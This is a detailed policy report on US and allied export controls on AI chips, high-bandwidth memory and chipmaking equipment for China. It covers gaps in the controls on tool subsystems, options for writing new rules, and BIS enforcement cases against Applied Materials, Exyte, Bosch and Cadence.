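The same rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies need to turn their own processors into useful AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. BIS added HBM to the entry for AI chips as 3A090.c and extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to cover it. The exemption for the 33 countries doesn't apply to HBM.

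BIS controls memory stacks whose bandwidth divided by area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Each of the six stacks in Nvidia's H200 supplies about 800 gigabytes per second, so if a stack measures 11 by 11 millimeters, its density is 6.6. A graphics-memory chip that supplies 64 gigabytes per second in a package of 12 by 14 millimeters has a density of about 0.4. BIS said that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. It divided by area because manufacturers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

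BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers and of approval for foreign companies' operations in China. A license exception allows suppliers from the United States and some allied countries to send stacks with a density below 3.3 to packaging plants, including in China, as long as the finished chip stays below the limits for AI processors. Depending on who owns the plant, it must confirm in writing that it has packaged the memory and sent it to the chip's designer, or return the finished chips to the supplier for counting. If a supplier sends 10,000 stacks and gets back chips containing only 9,850, it must explain the difference before doing more business with that plant or designer. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS.

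The control doesn't cover memory that is already in the same package as a processor; only the rules for the processor apply. For the first few months of 2025, a Chinese company therefore needed a license to buy HBM stacks on their own but not to buy Nvidia's H20, which contained them.

### Dutch and Japanese controls

Because of the exemptions, sales of many of the best foreign tools depend on Dutch and Japanese law. Since July 2023, Japan has required licenses for 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In September 2023, it began requiring licenses for ASML's newer immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. It extended the requirement to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, a year later and to some measuring and inspection equipment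 in April 2025.

These lists overlap with the American one but don't match it, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. The Netherlands can approve an immersion machine for a Chinese factory whose operator says it makes older chips, even if BIS would have refused. Neither country has matched the American system of extra restrictions on particular factories. After the 2022 rule, one commenter told BIS that no ally had imposed similar end-use controls on its own citizens. In late 2026, Congress was still considering a bill to press allies to align their rules.

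A factory can use immersion machines to make advanced-node chips if it prints a layer in several steps that line up to within a few nanometers. Chinese factories can still use the machines they already own, but BIS tried to limit how much those machines can be improved. The new entries cover tools that measure alignment and the shape of the wafer, along with equipment and software that increase the output of controlled lithography machines.

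### Stockpiles, servicing and neighboring buildings

China had plenty of time to buy tools before the controls took effect. Japan's controls began nine months after the American rule of October 2022, and the Dutch controls eleven months after. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for about half of ASML's sales of new machines, partly because the company was filling older orders. The December 2024 rule gave foreign sellers until the end of the month to comply with its two direct product rules.

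BIS also doesn't require a license to move a tool from a warehouse in China to the factory that bought it and was always meant to use it. The factory may still have trouble getting a supplier to install the tool, because separate restrictions apply to US persons and US parts.

Installed machines need spare parts, software updates and repairs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells suppliers to look into a service request if they doubt that the customer had a license for the machine, or if someone has modified it for more advanced production. This guidance only helps if the supplier is subject to the US rules. BIS also relies on service engineers for information. When a commenter warned that Chinese companies might resell entire production lines to military manufacturers, BIS replied that suppliers usually have staff on site. Stricter limits on servicing would make the machines harder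 to maintain, but would also leave fewer outsiders who could notice where the machines went.

BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a company can make advanced-node chips in one building and order less restricted tools for another. In December 2024 BIS made a bridge or tunnel between the two buildings a red flag. It now treats connected buildings as one facility unless it has confirmed in an advisory opinion that the second building doesn't make advanced-node chips. Unconnected buildings on the same site still count as separate facilities, even though engineers can easily walk between them.

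BIS left CXMT, China's largest DRAM manufacturer, off the December 2024 list, so suppliers had to work out for themselves which of its factories were advanced. At the same time, BIS created an exception that lets suppliers send some older equipment to a listed factory that doesn't make advanced-node chips. Only one company qualified at first. Its suppliers have to notify BIS 45 days before each shipment and confirm every year that the factory isn't using the equipment for advanced-node chips.

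BIS also required licenses for many listed parts going into machines that Chinese toolmakers build themselves, but left others uncontrolled.

### Foreign-owned factories in China

Some of the largest memory factories in China belong to South Korean companies. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Taiwan's TSMC has a logic factory in Nanjing. These companies need American tools, and after 2022 BIS gave them special treatment so that rules aimed at Chinese manufacturers wouldn't close their plants.

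It did this mainly through the validated end-user program. BIS approves a particular company and site in advance, and suppliers can then ship approved items there without getting a license for each order. Samsung and SK Hynix received this status for chipmaking tools in October 2023. The program had also included Chinese companies, and BIS removed three organizations from it in December 2024.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule revoking the authorizations for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and for the Dalian factory SK Hynix had bought from Intel. The rule took effect on December 31, the same day TSMC lost its authorization for Nanjing. BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not to let them add capacity or upgrade their technology.

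Annual licenses replaced the old authorizations. Business Recorder (2025) reported, a day before those authorizations ended, that the US government had approved Samsung's and SK Hynix's equipment shipments for 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) adds that the two companies would have to apply again every year. TSMC received a similar license, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Replaces Open-Ended China Fab Access with Annual Licenses*.

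Annual approval lets Washington stop deliveries without changing a rule, but also gives companies a reason to buy tools while they can. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both companies were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND factories through 2027, even though future access to Western tools was becoming less predictable. In October, Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they were modernizing their Chinese factories to make more advanced memory. Samsung said it was working closely with Washington. The upgrades are hard to reconcile with BIS's stated policy against them, unless BIS has made exceptions or the companies are relying on tools that don't need its approval.

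The Dalian factory has had more difficulty. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, reported in early November that Washington was holding back approval for American equipment there, which put a planned $45 billion investment in New York at risk. 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*, cites a December Reuters report that SK Hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm had dropped the plan to build two NAND factories. Solidigm had hoped to pay for them by expanding production in Dalian. The company says it is still considering various options and has not finalized any plans.

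If that account is right, the US government gave up a large investment at home to prevent an allied company from expanding in China. BIS could reasonably answer that a bigger NAND factory in Dalian would be hard to move if relations with China worsened. But Samsung and SK Hynix have to plan their production years ahead. 권 reported that, as of December 9, 2026, neither company had received its equipment license for 2027.

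## The subsystems inside chipmaking tools that the rules leave out

A Chinese company that can't import an advanced etching machine can try to build one with parts from the United States, Japan and Europe. US rules restrict some of these purchases, but they leave out many ordinary parts, most foreign-made ones and some Chinese buyers. In July 2025 the White House called for new controls on subsystems. As of early December 2026, BIS appeared not to have issued any.

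### Inside an etching machine

Plasma etching takes place in a near vacuum. A robot puts a wafer into a sealed chamber, where pumps keep the pressure at around one pascal, a hundred-thousandth of the pressure outside. Gas-flow controllers let in a precise mixture of gases. A generator turns the gas into plasma with radio-frequency power, often at 13.56 megahertz. A second generator usually draws charged particles down onto the wafer. The plasma eats away the exposed film, and the pumps remove the waste.

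The wafer lies on an electrostatic chuck, a plate that holds it with an electric charge and controls its temperature. If the edge of the wafer is slightly warmer than the center, the machine may etch the two at different rates, so the best chucks have many separately heated zones. Sensors track the pressure and the light from the plasma. The light changes once the machine has etched through the film.

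| Subsystem | What it does | Leading makers |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency generator | Powers the plasma | Advanced Energy and MKS (United States) |
| Vacuum pump | Removes air and waste gas | Edwards (Britain, with a Swedish owner), Ebara (Japan) |
| Gas-flow controller | Measures and sets the flow of each gas | Horiba and Fujikin (Japan) |
| Electrostatic chuck | Holds the wafer and controls its temperature | Shinko Electric and NGK (Japan) |
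| Wafer robot | Moves wafers in and out | Brooks Automation (United States), Rorze (Japan) |
| Vacuum valve | Seals the chamber and regulates its pressure | VAT (Switzerland) |
| Pressure sensor | Measures the near vacuum | MKS (United States) |

Applied Materials and Lam Research also design some of these parts themselves. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) testified to a House subcommittee that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems, and that toolmakers often design their machines to work with subsystems from several competing suppliers. A Chinese toolmaker that loses access to an American generator may therefore be able to switch to a Japanese one, though it would have to retest its etching process.

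In 3B001, BIS describes an advanced etching machine largely by what its subsystems do. The generator supplies the pulsed power, the valves switch the gas quickly, and the chuck contains the many temperature elements. A Chinese company that buys all three separately still has to design the chamber and develop the process, but it has much of a machine that BIS wouldn't let it import.

### Inside a lithography machine

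A lithography machine needs a light source, optics to focus the pattern, and a stage that moves the wafer at high speed while keeping it aligned to within a few nanometers. In machines that use deep ultraviolet light, the source is a gas laser. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, and the Japanese company Gigaphoton dominate the market for these lasers. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's lenses. ASML designs its own stages and has Dutch suppliers such as VDL.

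In an extreme ultraviolet machine, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times per second. The tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light, and mirrors from Zeiss direct it to the wafer. McGuire says that if one of these mirrors were the size of the Earth, its largest flaw would be less than two centimeters. The machine has more than 100,000 parts.

Zeiss doesn't sell these optics on the open market, so a Chinese toolmaker can't order them as it might order a pump. But Ball (2025), who testified at the same hearing, writes in *Export Control Loopholes* that US and allied companies may still sell China some parts even of extreme ultraviolet machines. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had warned about this years earlier. It noted that Chinese companies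 were already trying to make lithography components, and argued that strong controls would stop them from importing the parts to avoid that long and expensive work.

### Which parts need a license

BIS names some parts in its control codes, often for reasons unrelated to chips. It lists certain pressure sensors because uranium enrichment plants use them, and certain corrosion-resistant valves and pumps because chemical weapons plants could use them. In 2013 a sales manager at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that sent thousands of these pressure sensors to unauthorized buyers in China.

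The codes for tools also cover components "specially designed" for them. Under the EAR's definition, a component for use in a listed tool counts as specially designed unless an exclusion applies. Screws, springs and similar fasteners are excluded. So is a part that matches the function, performance, form and fit of one already used in a machine that BIS doesn't list, or lists only for antiterrorism reasons. A supplier can also get a part excluded by using records from the time of development to show that it developed the part for general use.

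A supplier can loosen the controls on an advanced part by also selling it for a simpler machine. Suppose an American company develops a generator for an advanced etching machine and sells it only for that machine. The generator needs a license for China, as the machine does. If the company also sells the generator for a simple machine in 3B991, a code for less advanced tools and their parts, the generator may no longer count as specially designed for the advanced machine. It would then be classified under 3B991 or as EAR99, and neither classification usually requires a license for China on its own.

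Even then, the supplier has to consider what the customer is doing. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, section 744.23 of the EAR, applies to "any item subject to the EAR and specified on the CCL" (the Commerce Control List). An exporter needs a license if it knows that such an item will help develop or produce chipmaking equipment in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement covers most of the codes for simpler chipmaking equipment as well as advanced equipment.

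The same control applies to companies that make components. If a Chinese company is building generators specially designed for listed tools, an American supplier needs a license to sell it listed electronics for those generators. The control also applies when a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country builds tools elsewhere, and when a foreign company first builds the American part into something larger. For example, a Chinese toolmaker can't avoid the control by opening a plant in Malaysia and asking a Korean company to fit American flow controllers into a gas cabinet. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended this part of the EAR again in November 2026 but mentioned no change for toolmakers in its summary.

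BIS generally presumes that it will deny licenses for these exports to Chinese companies. It reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item that doesn't need this license could do the same job. It also created a temporary general license for some Chinese companies that make less restricted parts at the direction of US or allied companies, because American toolmakers also have parts made in China.

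If the Chinese toolmaker is on the Entity List, the license requirement usually covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. McGuire says BIS has listed the vast majority of Chinese toolmakers. The rules also apply to goods already in China. Crowell & Moring reports that in January 2026 BIS imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Exyte, a German engineering company whose Shanghai affiliate admitted causing illegal transfers of about $2.8 million worth of semiconductor items.

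The next table shows whether a supplier needs a US license to sell each of four parts to various buyers in China. The American chuck is specially designed for an advanced etching machine, the American generator falls under 3B991, and the American valve is EAR99. The Japanese generator does the same job as the American one, and its controlled US content does not exceed the de minimis threshold. The supplier knows what each buyer does.

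| Buyer in China | American chuck | American generator | American valve | Japanese generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker on the Entity List | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlisted toolmaker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unlisted factory making advanced-node chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Factory making only older chips | Yes | No | No | No |
| Solar-panel maker | Yes | No | No | No |

### What slips through

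A supplier needs a license to sell an ordinary valve to an advanced-node factory, but not to sell it to an unlisted toolmaker building that factory's next machine. This is because the end-use control on toolmakers covers only items on the Commerce Control List, while the one on advanced-node factories also covers EAR99 goods.

An EAR99 part can still be important. An etching machine needs motors, bearings, power supplies and seals that can withstand corrosive gas. Many of these parts have ordinary uses and no export-control code of their own. A toolmaker that could buy them only in China might still finish its machine, but the machine might break down more often or contaminate more wafers.

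Foreign parts are probably the larger gap. According to McGuire, the allies restrict sales of components to China only if the components are specially designed for tools that the allies control for all of China. Japanese companies can generally sell generators and pumps even to toolmakers on the US Entity List. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 don't change this, because Japan and most of Europe are exempt.

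The Entity List also misses some companies. AMEC, one of China's best-known makers of etching machines, was not among the 140 entities added in December 2024. A listed toolmaker can also order through a subsidiary with another name. BIS tried to address this problem in 2025 with a rule it soon suspended. McGuire gives the example of GTX Semiconductor, which he says exists to get around the restrictions on ICRD, its listed parent.

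Spare parts are harder to trace. A supplier that knows a factory makes only older chips can usually sell it a generator listed under 3B991 without a license. The factory could order ten, install two and resell the rest to a toolmaker. The resale would be illegal if the factory knew what the generators were for. But BIS would have difficulty detecting the resale because, as IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* notes, it needs permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect sites in China.

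The end-use control also depends on what the supplier knows. Suppose a distributor in Suzhou orders 300 American flow controllers classified under 3B991 and says they are for solar panels. If the supplier reasonably believes this, it can ship them. If the distributor's website advertises parts for etching machines, the supplier has to ask more questions first.

### The AI Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, the Trump administration wrote that the United States and its allies restrict the major systems for chipmaking but do "not control many of the component sub-systems", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement*. The administration asked the Commerce Department to fill this gap, without naming particular subsystems or saying how to control them.

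The plan also proposed to encourage allies to "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill", which means not letting their suppliers take over the sales that American companies have to give up. If allies backfilled anyway, the government was to consider foreign direct product rules or "secondary tariffs". The plan recommended a diplomatic strategy with incentives for important allies, and agreements among smaller groups of countries so that the United States wouldn't have to rely only on large treaty bodies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for controls on civilian goods with military uses, works by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block new controls.

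The plan's other recommendations on export controls dealt mostly with finished chips. The government was to explore location checks in AI chips, watch more closely for diversion, and increase inspections in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no officer. To sell more American AI abroad, the Commerce Department was also to collect proposals from groups of companies for export packages that combine hardware, models and software.

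Ball, who helped draft the plan at the White House, told Congress four months later that gaps in the tool controls had "meaningfully enabled" China's progress in making advanced chips. He recommended trying diplomacy first and using the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy didn't succeed soon.

### The rule that BIS withdrew

BIS planned to carry out the export control parts of the Action Plan by September 30, 2026, the end of the fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier. It intended to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time.

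On February 26, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. The office announced on March 13 that BIS had withdrawn the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS gave no public reason for the withdrawal.

Despite its name, the withdrawn rule may have had nothing to do with subsystems. Its entry in the government's regulatory agenda described a plan to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. The entry didn't mention chipmaking equipment. BIS never published the draft, so it could have contained more than the agenda described. Still, the withdrawal is not good evidence that the administration rejected controls on subsystems.

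BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in its November 2026 rule on data centers, seven weeks after the deadline. Neither the new rule's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the changes mentions subsystems. BIS does not seem to have issued a separate rule on them by early December, more than 16 months after the Action Plan.

BIS can also act without a public rule. Section 744.23 allows it to notify a company that a license is required to send any item subject to the EAR to a particular buyer if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a restricted use. BIS could use this power to require a license even for EAR99 valves sent to an unlisted toolmaker. It must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days.

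In April 2026, BIS used company-specific letters to restrict shipments to chip factories. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reported that BIS's parent department had told several suppliers to stop sending certain tools and other materials to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. US officials believed the plants might make China's most advanced chips. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were thought to have received letters. No similar letter about parts for Chinese toolmakers appears to be public, but BIS doesn't routinely publish such letters and may have sent some.

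Trade policy and limited staff at BIS may explain part of the delay. Shortly before the House subcommittee's November 2025 hearing on subsystems, the administration agreed to a one-year pause on some export controls, according to The Star's *‘Close the loopholes’* (2025). Witnesses at the hearing complained of staff shortages at BIS, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

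Members of both parties have kept asking for action. In February 2026 the chairmen of the House China committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce. India Weekly reported that they wanted allies to adopt countrywide controls on "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously". Congress has also considered the MATCH Act, which would write controls on components into law.

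### How much Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign parts

The most detailed congressional evidence is about finished machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, examined sales by the five companies that dominate the world market: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. China accounted for 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

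McGuire draws on the same committee report. The five companies sold China at least $37 billion worth of tools in 2024, and the three American ones accounted for more than $20 billion of that. ASML sold China 15 to 20 immersion lithography machines a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024, which was 70 percent of its worldwide total. Five Chinese factories under comprehensive US controls were among the top 30 customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024.

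Chinese chip factories still bought a great many foreign machines, but these figures don't measure how many foreign parts go into Chinese machines. They do suggest that if only the United States restricted parts, suppliers in other countries might take over the sales. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies couldn't supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 percent. Some of this may have been stockpiling that would have happened anyway. But Japanese and European parts suppliers would have at least as good an opportunity to gain sales, because many subsystems are easier to replace than a whole lithography machine.

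McGuire says Chinese toolmakers have kept buying parts from allied suppliers, which has significantly weakened the US controls. He estimates that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometer chips, a technology that first reached the market in 2004. This estimate suggests a large gap in skill, but it is about complete machines, and poor parts are only one possible reason for the gap.

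Chinese toolmakers give a more optimistic account. Gerald Yin, the founder of AMEC, said in 2024 that China's supply chain for chipmaking tools could reach basic self-sufficiency that summer, although it still had problems with quality and reliability. Yin has a business interest in sounding confident, but his statement and McGuire's can both be true, because a toolmaker may be able to find a Chinese version of every part without being able to build a competitive machine from them.

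*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says people too often argue about controls on the equipment industry without any real-world data. For subsystems, the most useful public data would be the share of each type that Chinese toolmakers import and how their machines perform with domestic versions. CSET recommended that the US government study which components are real chokepoints. If BIS has done so, it doesn't seem to have published the results.

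### Four ways to write a rule

BIS could list subsystems by performance, widen its end-use control, name more toolmakers, or extend a foreign direct product rule to parts.

| Design | Reach | Easiest way around it | Cost to US suppliers | Dependence on allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of subsystems | Any buyer in China | A part just below the limits | Lost sales to civilian buyers as well | High, unless only US companies make the part |
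| Wider end-use control | Any toolmaker in China, but only for items subject to the EAR | A distributor that lies about the use | More customer checks and some lost sales | High |
| More Entity List entries | All items subject to the EAR, but only for named companies | A new or unlisted company | Lost sales to those companies | High |
| Foreign direct product rule | Many foreign parts as well | Parts made without US technology | Fairer competition now, but a reason for others to avoid US technology | Low in law, high in practice |

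Widening the end-use control would take the least drafting. If BIS deleted the words "and specified on the CCL" from the two places where they limit the control on toolmakers, the EAR99 valve would need a license. The change wouldn't affect a solar-panel maker that buys the same valve. But it would bind mainly American suppliers, and they would still have to find out who their distributors' customers were.

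A list would be easier to enforce because a customs officer can check a generator's model number more easily than a buyer's plans. McGuire also argues that countrywide controls leave far fewer chances for diversion inside China. The ban on extreme ultraviolet machines supports his argument, since IAPS considers the most effective controls to be those that kept the most advanced machines out of China entirely. But only ASML makes those machines, while several companies in different countries make pumps and generators.

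BIS would also have to choose the limits well. A limit on generators, for instance, could combine power, pulse rate and how quickly the generator adjusts to changes in the plasma. Nvidia designed chips for China to stay within published limits. A parts maker could similarly slow its generator just enough to stay outside the code, and the toolmaker might recover some of the performance with better software.

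Allies could probably copy a list of controlled items more easily than the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that allies often have no equivalent to the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. But they can generally introduce some controls on advanced chips and equipment, so a lack of legal authority doesn't fully explain why their controls are weaker. Controlling certain chucks would fit Japan's existing system better than banning all sales to Naura.

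The foreign direct product rule wouldn't require allies to agree. McGuire proposes suspending the exemptions for 33 countries until each matches the US controls, and applying the Footnote 5 rule to every Chinese toolmaker. He notes that the United States took a similar approach when it built the coalition for export controls on Russia in 2022. As evidence that this would work, he points out that American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese factories slowed in the three months after the December 2024 rule. Three months is a short period, and American sales are weak evidence of how a Japanese parts supplier would respond.

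The rule would also be harder to apply to parts than to machines, which it covers mainly because they contain chips. A generator, robot or flow controller almost certainly contains chips too, but a ceramic chuck, a rubber seal or a lens may not. To cover a part without chips, the government would have to show that the supplier had used relevant US technology or equipment in some other way, which would be harder to prove.

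### The suppliers' objections

Suppliers can argue that many subsystems are widely available and have little to do with military technology. Vacuum pumps go into machines for freeze-drying food and coating glass. Flow controllers regulate gas in drug manufacturing, and radio-frequency generators help make solar panels and flat screens. A broad rule could force BIS to review thousands of harmless orders, while Chinese toolmakers could still buy their parts from Japan or Germany. The case-by-case policy in section 744.23 partly accounts for this problem, but suppliers still have to apply for a license and wait.

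The controls could hurt research as well as sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) called China the largest market for chipmaking equipment and argued that revenue from China is critical to the success of American chip companies. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* finds that restrictions have sped up Chinese efforts to replace American suppliers with Chinese or other foreign ones. A toolmaker might design its next machine around a Japanese generator, even if BIS would approve an American one, because it can't be sure of getting spare parts for the American one later.

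China could also retaliate. Ball cites China's recent controls on rare earths and rare-earth magnets as proof that it is willing to use cheap but essential goods as leverage. Many motors in pumps and robots contain these magnets, so the American companies that lost Chinese sales might also lose Chinese supplies.

Supporters accept that the controls have costs. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, used the term "jet-engine strategy" for restricting tools and subsystems instead of the final product, and acknowledged that it could be expensive for the United States. The reasoning is that China would stay dependent on foreign chips if it couldn't make its own. BIS (2024) described controls on tools and "related parts and components" as central to slowing China's production of advanced-node chips.

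The objection that these parts are widely available is strongest for ordinary pumps and valves and weakest for the most precise generators, chucks and optics, which few companies can make. That favors a short list, agreed with Japan and the main European suppliers, over a rule that covers every part. The test in the lawmakers' February letter, whether China can make the item itself, is a sensible starting point. BIS would need to keep the list current, because controlling a part gives Chinese companies another reason to develop it.

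Delay also gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The government revealed in its July 2025 Action Plan which kind of goods it intended to restrict, and a few hundred spare generators are easier to store than a whole lithography machine.

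## The Applied Materials penalty and the enforcement of tool controls

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment without licenses to a Chinese foundry on the Entity List. The company had moved part of its production to South Korea and wrongly concluded that the machines no longer counted as American. The penalty was the second-highest in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the agency's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The highest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 over sales to Huawei.

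### From Massachusetts to South Korea

The customer was SMIC, China's leading foundry, which bought 180 tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. The machines in this case were ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into a wafer to change how parts of it conduct electricity. They fall under 3B991, the code for less advanced tools, so Applied Materials had been able to ship them to SMIC without a license.

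The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how the company built and shipped its implanters. A plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, built the main modules of each implanter and shipped them to China. The outer enclosure and the unit that connects the machine to the factory came from Singapore. In spring 2020 the company's trade staff expected new restrictions on customers such as SMIC and began to plan a "dual-build" process. The Gloucester plant would start building the modules after SMIC placed an order, then send them to a Korean subsidiary with the parts needed to finish them. The subsidiary would complete and test the modules and ship them to SMIC.

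On September 25, 2020, BIS informed Applied Materials by letter that it needed a license to send SMIC certain items, including anything under 3B991. The next day a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS put SMIC and several subsidiaries on the Entity List on December 18, which extended the license requirement to everything subject to the EAR. Applied Materials applied for licenses to ship directly from Gloucester but used the Korean route without waiting for the answers.

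Applied Materials sent SMIC the main modules of 54 implanters between March 23, 2021 and June 3, 2022. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments, one in November 2020 and one in July 2022. The $252,500,300 penalty was the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, so the transactions were worth $126,250,150. The completed shipments accounted for $118,450,150 of this, or about $2.2 million per implanter.

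According to BIS's schedule of violations, 29 of the 54 unlicensed shipments went to SMNC, a SMIC subsidiary in Beijing. SMIC had urged Applied Materials to hurry because implanters were the bottleneck in SMNC's expansion, so the shipments probably helped SMIC add capacity sooner.

### A customs test in an export case

Applied Materials relied on "substantial transformation", a test that customs officials use to decide where an imported product comes from. Roughly, a product comes from the last country where work turned it into something new and different, so bread baked in Canada from American flour is Canadian. The company's trade staff made a checklist for this test and gave much weight to the hours of labor in Korea. Its computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block when a shipment passed the checklist.

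The test appears nowhere in the EAR. A correct analysis would have gone as follows:

1. Is the item of US origin? Production of these modules began in Massachusetts for a particular Chinese order, and nearly all the remaining parts came from there too. Assembly and testing in Korea didn't make them foreign.
2. If so, it is subject to the EAR wherever it is. The de minimis share doesn't matter, because that calculation applies only to foreign-made items.
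3. Who will receive it? SMIC was on the Entity List, so every shipment after December 18, 2020 needed a license.

The company would have had to work out how much controlled US content the machine contained, and whether a foreign direct product rule applied, only if the answer to the first question had been "no". Labor hours don't count in any of these steps.

BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the rules and didn't charge it with knowingly breaking them. But the company was an experienced exporter that had applied for more than 1,100 licenses, and its trade staff recognized that they couldn't avoid the restrictions by shipping controlled American parts to SMIC from another country. The company also kept supplying implanters to all its other customers from Gloucester. Some of the modules for SMIC were only stored in Korea before going on to China, which would be hard to describe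 as a transformation under any test.

The case doesn't settle how much work abroad or foreign content would make a machine foreign. ArentFox Schiff wrote that it raises significant questions about how companies should treat items assembled abroad. BIS relied on a combination of facts: production started in the United States, the Korean line served one restricted customer, and little or nothing came from suppliers elsewhere. Its reasoning wouldn't necessarily cover machines from a Korean plant that builds implanters for customers all over Asia, buys half its parts in Japan and Korea, and keeps American parts in general stock, though the direct product rules of December 2024 now might. A company that moves a whole production line abroad therefore has a better legal argument than one that moves only the final steps, but more American jobs are lost.

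### Exyte and transfers inside China

The Bureau of Industry and Security took action against Exyte, a German company that designs and builds factories, even though Exyte had not exported anything. Between March 2021 and March 2022, its Shanghai affiliate arranged for Chinese distributors to deliver 884 items to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, which was building a chip factory. The items were mostly flowmeters and pressure transmitters, with an average price of about $3,200, and all were EAR99, according to the bureau's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*.

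The affiliate knew who the customer was but didn't realize that US law applied to a sale between two companies in China. BIS charged Exyte with causing 13 violations, and the company paid $1.5 million even though it had reported the violations itself. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke sees the case as a reminder that disclosure can reduce a penalty without eliminating it.

### Bosch and the direct product rule

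Bosch's sensors were German-made, and BIS classified them as EAR99. But most of the models contained parts that Bosch had made with a foreign company's epitaxy machines, which grow thin crystal layers on a wafer. Because those machines were direct products of US technology, those models fell under the rule for Huawei. The automotive software also fell under the rule, because a Bosch subsidiary tested it on microcontrollers that came from US technology.

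The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces the sensor sales to an email of August 25, 2020, in which a trade compliance employee told the sensor business that the new rule wouldn't affect products with less than 25 percent US content. The employee had confused the direct product rule with the de minimis rule.

Bosch had several chances to correct the mistake. In September 2020 a packaging company warned Bosch that the packaging company's equipment probably brought the sensors under the rule. Bosch's American compliance staff sent detailed questions two days later, but an executive replied that the sensor business wasn't affected and was busy with the chip shortage. In February 2021 the supplier of the epitaxy machines asked a Bosch factory to certify that it wouldn't use them to make products for Huawei. Another compliance employee gave the right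 advice, but the factory relied on the old email and signed. Employees later signed more certificates without understanding that the certificates covered Huawei.

Bosch made 109 illegal sales worth $72.4 million over four years. For most of that time the company, with more than 400,000 employees, had one person in the United States working mainly on US export controls and a second who helped part-time while also handling customs and tariffs. Bosch reported the sales voluntarily and agreed to a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the goods. The U.S. Department of Justice declined to prosecute. In *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), David Peters, enforcement chief of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the case both a warning and an example of the benefits of self-disclosure.

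### Cadence and the customer with two names

BIS listed the National University of Defense Technology in February 2015 because the university used American components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work. Cadence violated the controls when its Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the name Central South CAD Center, even though the subsidiary's staff recognized the customer.

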